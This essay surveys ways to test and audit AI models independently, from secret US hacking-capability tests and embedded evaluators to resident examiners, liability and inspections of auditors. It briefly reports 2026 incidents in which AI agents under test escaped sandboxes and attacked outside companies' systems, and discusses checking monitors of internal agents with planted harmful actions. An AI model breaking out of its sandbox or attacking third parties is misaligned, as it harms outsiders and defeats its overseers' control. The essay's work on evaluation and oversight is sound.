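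Taking part in the US tests of AI models' hacking powers is voluntary. The White House completed the framework for the tests by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), but had not released it by September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). In October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that the framework was still secret and that Democrats were demanding answers. A handful of technology companies had seen the main points, and a non-profit had sued to obtain the document, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (IAPP, 2026).

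There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but keeping the procedure secret is harder to justify. If the procedure is secret, outsiders can't tell what happens when a model does alarmingly well, or whether every developer gets the same treatment.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. It wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers' money. But their main customer is the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they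 might hesitate to say that the standard is wrong.

The Energy Department offers a narrower service. SC Media's *DOE, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory partner on AI testbed* describes Mjölnir, a platform the department and the laboratory built for utilities, grid operators and their suppliers. A user uploads a model, and the platform attacks it to measure how easily someone could manipulate it or make it leak information. Livermore tests models that a power company wants to rely on, unlike the executive order, which is about models that might attack a power grid.

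Livermore sells neither models nor electricity, which makes it fairly independent of the companies it serves. But a utility can upload only a model it has a copy of, such as one it trained to forecast electricity demand, and not a closed general-purpose model that it rents from a developer.

### A network of specialised labs

MITRE hoped that labs across the US would form a network "for public good". Its August 2024 overview lists only one copy of its own lab, a healthcare lab at the University of Massachusetts. The overview gives no figures for that lab's staff, budget or assessments, and it is unclear what the lab has done since. In 2026 MITRE proposed another medical lab, with the National Institutes of Health, which suggests that the first had not yet met the need, at least for medical research.

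The main argument for a network is expertise. A lab attached to a medical school can ask a pharmacist whether an error in a discharge letter is dangerous, which a general testing institute might struggle to judge. The main drawback is cost, because every lab needs its own managers, security and equipment. Suppose a lab costs £2 million a year to keep open, plus £20,000 for each assessment. The average cost per assessment would be £40,000 if one lab did 100 a year, and £120,000 if five labs shared the same 100.

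Labs can reduce this by sharing their most expensive equipment, for example through a facility like MITRE's Federal AI Sandbox. MITRE rates the sandbox's 248 H100 chips at one exaflops, or 10¹⁸ operations a second. A model with a trillion parameters needs at least 13 such chips for its weights, so the sandbox could hold about 19 copies, which is plenty for many kinds of test.

The sandbox does not have enough computing power to build a leading model. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The sandbox would take more than three years to perform that many at its full rated speed. A network of labs would therefore still depend on developers for the models it most needed to test.

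Developers would have reason to refuse. If each lab had a 1% chance a year of letting someone steal the weights, the chance of a theft from at least one of five labs with copies would be nearly 5% a year. A network is better suited to assessing products such as the discharge-letter assistant, where the lab needs specialist knowledge more than the weights.

### A commercial market

The UK government counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market. Together they added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, an average of about £1.9 million each. The government thinks the total could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to using AI come down, which would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. Third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market, so these totals are a poor guide to independent testing.

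A market can grow with demand and costs taxpayers little. But the client usually chooses and pays the assessor, so a strict firm may lose business to a lenient one. This problem is likely to be worse among the leading AI developers because there are so few of them. An AI evaluator with five clients would lose a fifth of them if it offended one, while an accountancy firm with 1,000 clients would lose only 0.1%.

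Buyers also struggle to tell good firms from bad ones. The British roadmap considered three kinds of certificate that might help:

| What gets the certificate | What the hospital would learn | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A person | The assessor has suitable training | The firm gives the assessor two days for a two-week job |
| A process | The firm follows an accepted method | The method doesn't suit discharge letters |
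| An organisation | Someone has checked the firm's competence and impartiality | The firm sends its least experienced staff |

The government decided to prepare for certifying people first, through a consortium that would begin with a voluntary code of ethics. This is probably the easiest place to start, because trained assessors can adopt new methods, whereas a certified process may soon be out of date. But it is also the least direct remedy for pressure from clients, because a certified assessor's employer still wants the client to come back.

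The roadmap also promised an £11 million innovation fund for new methods of assurance. That is about 1% of the market's estimated value in 2024. If most of it reached small third-party firms, though, they could benefit, since they see little commercial reward for research.

The government that made these plans left office in 2026, and GOV.UK now labels the roadmap as a publication of the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government". The new government can decide whether to carry out the plans, and the label doesn't mean that it has abandoned them.

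### Auditing the leading developers

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a more demanding market for the few companies with the most capable models. Private auditors, some of them non-profits, would check developers' safety and security claims against confidential evidence. They would examine the whole company, including things a test of one finished model could miss, such as how the company uses models internally, how well it protects them from theft and how it makes safety decisions.

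The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 is the best of current practice. Auditors at this level rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential material, take less on trust and consider the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

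Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all developers of frontier models, and level 2 soon for those closest to the state of the art. Each audit finding would come with conditions and lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true. For example, a finding that a developer's monitoring works for the models its staff use now could lapse when the developer gives them a new one.

The auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and anyone moving between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before starting the new job. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop around for a favourable opinion. These rules deal with the most obvious conflicts of interest, but developers would still be paying their auditors, and Brundage and colleagues say the field should urgently explore other ways to fund audits.

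Several of them work for organisations that might do the audits or benefit from them, including METR, Apollo Research, the testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. That is a reason to look closely at their case for more auditing, but it also means they know what auditors currently can't see.

There may not be enough auditors. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's June 2026 plan for federal regulation relied on certified assessors who did not yet exist. *The FRONTIER Act*, a bill from the Office of Rep. Trahan, would license outside bodies to assess whether the largest developers' safety plans, governance and monitoring are adequate. A licence can reassure a developer that an assessor is qualified, but training people who can find a flaw in a leading company's monitoring takes longer than creating a licence.

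### Testers inside the developers

In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that this would let evaluators examine risks from developers' internal use of AI in more depth, with tighter security than remote access. An evaluator working on the developer's computers doesn't need to move the model weights off them.

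GovAI recommends starting with three subjects: how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and how well aligned its models are. The work should be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way to escalate urgent concerns. A developer may train and deploy a new model in less than three months, so the escalation procedure could matter more than the reports.

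Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) supports the idea but warns that it "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings don't affect decisions. Apollo wants evaluators to test specific claims the developer has made. If a developer claims that its monitoring catches 99% of harmful actions, an evaluator could plant 200 such actions. If the claim were true, the monitoring should miss about two, so ten misses would be strong evidence against it.

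Apollo is one of the organisations taking part in OpenAI's first embedded assessments, so it knows the work first-hand and stands to gain from more of it. The developers can also end the arrangement. An evaluator who has worked among a company's staff for a year and hopes to stay for another may find it awkward to publish a damaging report.

Government examiners would be harder to dismiss. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American proposal from November, would place teams of federal examiners permanently inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. It has three parts:

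1. **A hazard scale.** NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define levels of danger and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would publish them within six months.
2. **Resident examiners.** They would have full access to buildings and models, and would review safeguards while a model was in development. They would deal only with national security, leaving content moderation and business decisions alone.
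3. **Consequences.** For AI in high-risk military and intelligence work, companies would have to test products independently before use and disclose known risks. A company that knowingly concealed a serious risk could be liable for the resulting harm.

The scale is based on the categories for nuclear facilities and the safety levels for biological laboratories, and the idea of examiners comes from the supervision of large banks and nuclear plants. The comparison with laboratories is only partly helpful, because a developer may not know how dangerous a model is until it has finished training and testing it, whereas biologists usually know which pathogen they are handling before they choose a room for it. The initial hazard level would therefore have to be a forecast, and examiners would need the power to raise it during training.

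The proposal has no estimate of how many examiners the government would need or what they would cost. The government would compete for them with companies that can pay far more. Examiners who stay at one company for years may also come to see its problems as normal.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, uses a scenario about an imaginary developer to describe a way to reduce both problems. Resident examiners follow the company's work from day to day. A separate test team joins them 45 days before the company starts using a new model internally. The team comes from a national laboratory that has special powers over hiring and pay. Each specialist on the team tests the same kind of risk at every developer, so they can notice when one company's safeguards are unusually weak.

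The timing is a clear improvement on the executive order, which gives the government access only before a model goes to outside partners. Several of the 2026 incidents involved unreleased models, so tests just before release would have come too late to prevent them.

None of these examiners would help the hospital much. A wrong dose in a discharge letter is not a threat to national security, and an examiner at the developer would never see the hospital's records system.

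### Who pays when a test does harm

In 2026, agents under test attacked outsiders from facilities run by a government institute, a private company and a developer, so choosing one of these types of operator does not by itself make a facility safe. MITRE's network has had no publicly known incident of this kind, but it has not published comparable tests either.

The companies whose systems an agent entered during Irregular's tests of Anthropic's models had no contract with Irregular. They might have a claim against Irregular, Anthropic or both. The two firms could avoid a dispute by agreeing beforehand which of them would pay, and telling victims whom to contact.

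An evaluator may be able to cover ordinary incidents by raising its prices. At a rate of one incident in 10,000 runs, 5,000 simulated attacks would cause half an incident on average. If each incident cost its victims £200,000, the expected cost would be £100,000, or £20 per simulation. But a single loss of £10 million would be more than five times what the average British assurance company adds to the economy in a year, and a small firm might close before the victims received anything.

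Organisations usually insure against rare, large losses. Some insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle those requests quickly. They also want public buyers to require developers to have explicit cover for AI risks. An insurer that would have to pay for a breakout would probably ask to see the network settings before agreeing to cover it, so a second organisation would have a reason to check them.

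Evaluators also want legal protection, because a developer could sue someone who gets around its safeguards during a test. Brundage and colleagues support "safe harbours" for good-faith testers who follow accepted practice, as long as the protection doesn't leave people who are harmed with nobody to sue. The simplest way to do this would be to stop developers from suing testers while still letting outsiders sue both.

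Lawmakers have concentrated on developers. In October 2026 a House Democrat published a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A developer that expected to pay for an outside evaluator's mistakes would have a reason to inspect the evaluator's sandbox, but also to allow fewer outside tests.

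### Who checks the checkers

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the US. The new body would be a non-profit with government-approved standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good the audits are.

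The FRONTIER Act takes a lighter approach. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress, report every year on whether auditors remain independent of the companies they audit.

Independence is worth checking, but it would not have prevented the incidents at AISI or Irregular. AISI takes no fees from developers but still left internet access open for too long. Irregular's main failures were an overlooked domain name and a misunderstanding about a connection. An inspector who read only contracts and accounts would have missed all three problems.

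Inspectors could test evaluators' competence directly, as medical laboratories are tested with samples whose contents the organiser already knows. An inspector could plant ten faults in a model and require each evaluator to find at least eight. An evaluator that finds 90% of faults would pass about 93% of the time, while one that finds half of them would pass about 5% of the time. The inspector could also put a decoy server outside the sandbox, made to look like a real company's, and measure how long the evaluator takes to notice an agent contacting it.

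The inspectors would need this for government testers too. AISI deserves credit for publishing a detailed account of its own failure, but it chose what to investigate and what to release. Under Executive Order 14409, the public can't see enough to know whether the classified tests have gone wrong.

### Paying for a tester without choosing it

A developer can fund testing without hiring the testers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but a power company can't replace an inspector it dislikes. If ten AI developers each paid £10 million a year into a fund, it would raise £100 million every year, as much as the British government first promised AISI's predecessor. A public body could assign evaluators to developers and rotate the assignments every few years. Developers could object to an evaluator because it worked for a rival,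 but not because it had published an unwelcome report.

A voluntary fund would be vulnerable because any developer could leave after a bad result. Some companies now support mandatory testing. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for internal tests, independent assessments and government tests, and would make the government tests mandatory before the most advanced models are released. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also wants a federal role in testing. Microsoft can afford the tests more easily than a start-up could, so a law based on its plan should set fees by company size and limit the mandatory tests to the models that need them.

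Ordinary products don't need a national fund, because buyers can share the cost of an assessment. Ten hospitals that wanted the discharge-letter assistant could choose an assessor together and split a £40,000 bill, paying £4,000 each. The company would have to cooperate to win their business, but it would have no say in who assessed the product. Each hospital would still need to test the assistant with its records system and watch how carefully its doctors read the drafts.
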